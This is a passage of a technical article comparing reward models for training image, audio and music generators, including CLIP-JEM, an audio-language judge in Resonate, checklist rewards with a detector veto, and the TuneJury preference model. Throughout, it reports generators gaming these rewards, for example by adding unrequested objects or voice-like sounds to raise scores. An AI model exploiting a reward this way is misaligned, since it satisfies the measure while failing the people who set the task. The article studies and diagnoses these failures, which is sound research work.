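| CLIPAG, large | Yes | 47.6 | 33.4 |
| CLIP-JEM, ViT-B/32 | No | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| CLIP-JEM, large | No | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| CLIP-JEM, largest | No | 23.4 | 33.5 |

At the same size, CLIP-JEM produced much more natural pictures than CLIPAG and did not need altered copies. The CLIP score does not measure this improvement well. The ViT-B/32 version of CLIP-JEM has the highest score in the table and the second-worst Fréchet distance. The model that calculated the scores was also a ViT-B/32, so the two models probably share errors.

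CLIP-JEM is also harder to mislead when it only scores finished images. The team used pictures from Imagic, a program that edits photographs according to a text, along with the unedited photographs and images of pure noise. They then attacked the edited pictures to lower their scores and the others to raise them:

| Image | CLIP | CLIP after attack | CLIP-JEM | CLIP-JEM after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
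| Edited to match the text | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.202 | 0.195 |
| Unedited | 0.274 | 0.355 | 0.181 | 0.187 |
| Noise | 0.203 | 0.304 | 0.091 | 0.096 |

After the attacks, CLIP scored noise far above the correctly edited pictures. CLIP-JEM kept the right order, but its margin between edited and unedited photographs shrank to less than 0.01. These attacks change each color value by at most two brightness levels, so they provide little evidence about how CLIP-JEM would hold up against a generator that can change the whole picture.

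Training the largest CLIP-JEM model took ten days on eight A40 GPUs. The method also does little to correct CLIP's difficulty with spatial arrangement. On a benchmark of complex prompts, the largest model scored 0.08 for spatial relations, below Stable Diffusion 2's 0.13, although it did better on colors and textures. The images it generates for any one prompt look much alike.

Ganz and Elad also used CLIP-JEM to guide diffusion models trained without text, and the example pictures show what the prompts describe. There is good evidence that attack training makes gradients more meaningful. But Ganz and Elad did not use either encoder as a reward for fine-tuning a generator's weights, so the evidence doesn't show how long a generator could train on such a score before its outputs got worse.

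### Asking a judge instead

A more thorough change is to replace the cosine with a model that receives the output and answers a question about it. *Resonate* does this for audio. Its reward comes from Qwen2.5-Omni, an audio-language model, which has to answer yes or no to whether a clip contains the sound events that the prompt describes. As with the artifact detector, the reward depends on the probabilities of the two answers:

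p_yes / (p_yes + p_no).

The judge needs to produce only one word, so scoring takes fairly little compute. On a collection of clips rated by people, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the human ratings, compared with 0.48 for CLAP.

*Resonate* compares the two rewards on the same generator, using 1,500 test prompts that often combine several events:

| Reward | CLAP score | Judge's score | Predicted production quality |
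|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.458 | 0.651 | 5.92 |
| CLAP score | 0.479 | 0.711 | 6.06 |
| Audio-language model judge | 0.476 | 0.737 | 6.06 |

Training on each reward gave the best result on that reward's own measure, but the model trained on the judge came closer to the best CLAP score than the model trained on CLAP came to the best judge score. Training on CLAP still achieved 70 percent of the gain in judge score that training on the judge did, and production quality was practically the same. These results are modest evidence in favor of the judge.

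The evidence that training on a judge works better than training on CLAP is weak because the evaluation used a judge related to the one used in training. Any error the two judges share would favor the generator trained on the judge. The listening test covered only ten clips per system and did not include the generator trained on CLAP, so it can't settle which reward produces audio that sounds better to people.

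The judge's question also covers only whether the events are present, not whether they occur in the right order, so a generator might still get a high reward for playing them all at once. A developer who cares about order should add a separate question about it and use clips with known sequences to check that the judge can tell different orders apart.

In *Resonate*, the judge's score was highest, at 0.737, when the level of random noise added during sampling was 0.7. The score fell to 0.732 at a level of 0.9, and the paper warns that noise this strong can easily lead to reward hacking. More noise lets the generator try more unusual outputs, which helps it find both improvements and exploits. The paper doesn't describe what the exploits sounded like.

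### How generators exploit judges

Question-answering judges can be exploited too, as they were by the diffusion model that wrote "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. They can also miss defects, as ORM usually did on the image pairs from Hong and colleagues. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", ORM gave the clean image 0.60 and the defective one the maximum score of 1.0.

More detailed questions do not solve the problem by themselves. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn each of 10,000 prompts into a checklist averaging about 18 yes-or-no questions. A judge answered the questions for every image, and the reward was the share of yes answers. They trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev on this reward and on several combinations of rewards, including a preference model they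 had trained on about 5 million human votes.

Two other language models then compared the results with images from the original generator on 1,000 prompts, so 50 percent would mean no change:

| Reward | Wins, judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash | Wins, judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score, PickScore, HPS and others | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Checklist only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference model only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
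| Checklist and preference model | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Both, with a check for unwanted additions | 64.2% | 56.1% |

Training on the checklist alone made the images lose detail and sometimes leave out the requested style or scenery. The first row is an existing recipe that includes the plain CLIP score, but it combines so many rewards that its poor result can't be attributed to CLIP.

Adding the preference model to the checklist helped, but it also led to a new exploit in which the generator sometimes inserted extra objects to make the requested content easier for the judge to recognize. For example, when a prompt described toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator also put a solid wooden toy horse on the table.

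Ban and colleagues responded by adding questions about things that should not be in the picture. When they used these questions for every prompt, the images also lost wanted detail, and in one example the background became plain white. They therefore used the questions only for prompts that call for strict adherence, which raised the win rate from 60.5 to 64.2 percent.

Looking through 205 failures of this version, they found garbled text that nobody had requested and photographic images where the prompt specified another style. They added detectors for both faults, but only as a veto. If z is the preference reward, standardized to an average of zero, and v is 1 when a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the generator gets

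z − v · max(z, 0).

The veto cancels a positive preference reward when a detector finds a fault but adds no reward when it finds none, so the generator gains nothing from images that merely satisfy the detectors. Adding the detectors' outputs as an ordinary reward instead gave a win rate of 52.6 percent, compared with 63.5 percent for the veto.

The veto did not improve on the 64.2 percent reached without it. Averaging the weights of the generators trained with and without the veto gave 66.0 percent. In blind votes by users of a public leaderboard, this averaged generator scored 69 Elo points higher than the original, which corresponds to winning about 60 percent of direct comparisons. The votes favored the combination but don't show what each part contributed. Each experiment used only one random seed.

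### Learned preference rewards for music

Music generators can also train on a model of what people like. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TuneJury*, trained a small network on about 17,500 pairs of clips for which human judgments were available. It gives each clip a score s, and the predicted probability that people prefer clip A to clip B is

σ(s(A) − s(B)),

where σ is the logistic function. On 2,035 new pairs, it predicted the preferred clip 70.9 percent of the time. It was right about 97 percent of the time when the two scores differed by more than 2.6, but no better than guessing when they were almost equal. Small gains in this reward therefore mean little.

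TuneJury still relies partly on CLAP, so it may share some of CLAP's errors. Its inputs are CLAP's vectors for the audio and the prompt, plus audio features from MERT, a network trained on music. It mainly measures how good the music sounds. Some of its training data had no prompts, and in another part the raters had not seen the prompts. A developer who needs the music to fit the prompt should combine TuneJury with a reward that measures that fit.

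*Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* describes a competition entry that used TuneJury in two ways. During training, the generator received each clip's TuneJury score as an additional input, so users could later request a high score. The team then generated about 630 clips, ranked them by an equal mix of TuneJury and CLAP scores, and continued training with extra copies of the best 64.

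| Version | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | CLAP score | TuneJury score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training with scores as input | 0.468 | 0.262 | 0.03 |
| After further training on the best clips | 0.432 | 0.290 | 0.52 |

All three measures improved, but they all depend on the same CLAP model. The result is consistent with a real improvement, though listeners would have to confirm it.

The team also found that TuneJury's scores for complete recordings partly reflected whether they contained singing. When the team used these scores as the input, the generator, which was supposed to make instrumental music, learned to raise its TuneJury score by adding voice-like sounds. Scoring only the instrumental part of each recording, with all other settings the same, lowered the Fréchet distance from 0.515 to 0.337. The generator still occasionally produced traces of a voice, so the team ran vocal-removal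 software on every finished clip three times.

The TuneJury developers adjusted the starting noise of two generators to raise each clip's TuneJury score, with different results. TangoFlux started with low scores, and its clips moved closer to real music and matched their prompts better. Clips from a small version of Stable Audio Open started with higher scores and got worse on both measures as their scores rose. Optimizing the same reward can thus improve a weak generator's output but degrade a stronger one's, so developers who change generators should retest how far to optimize.
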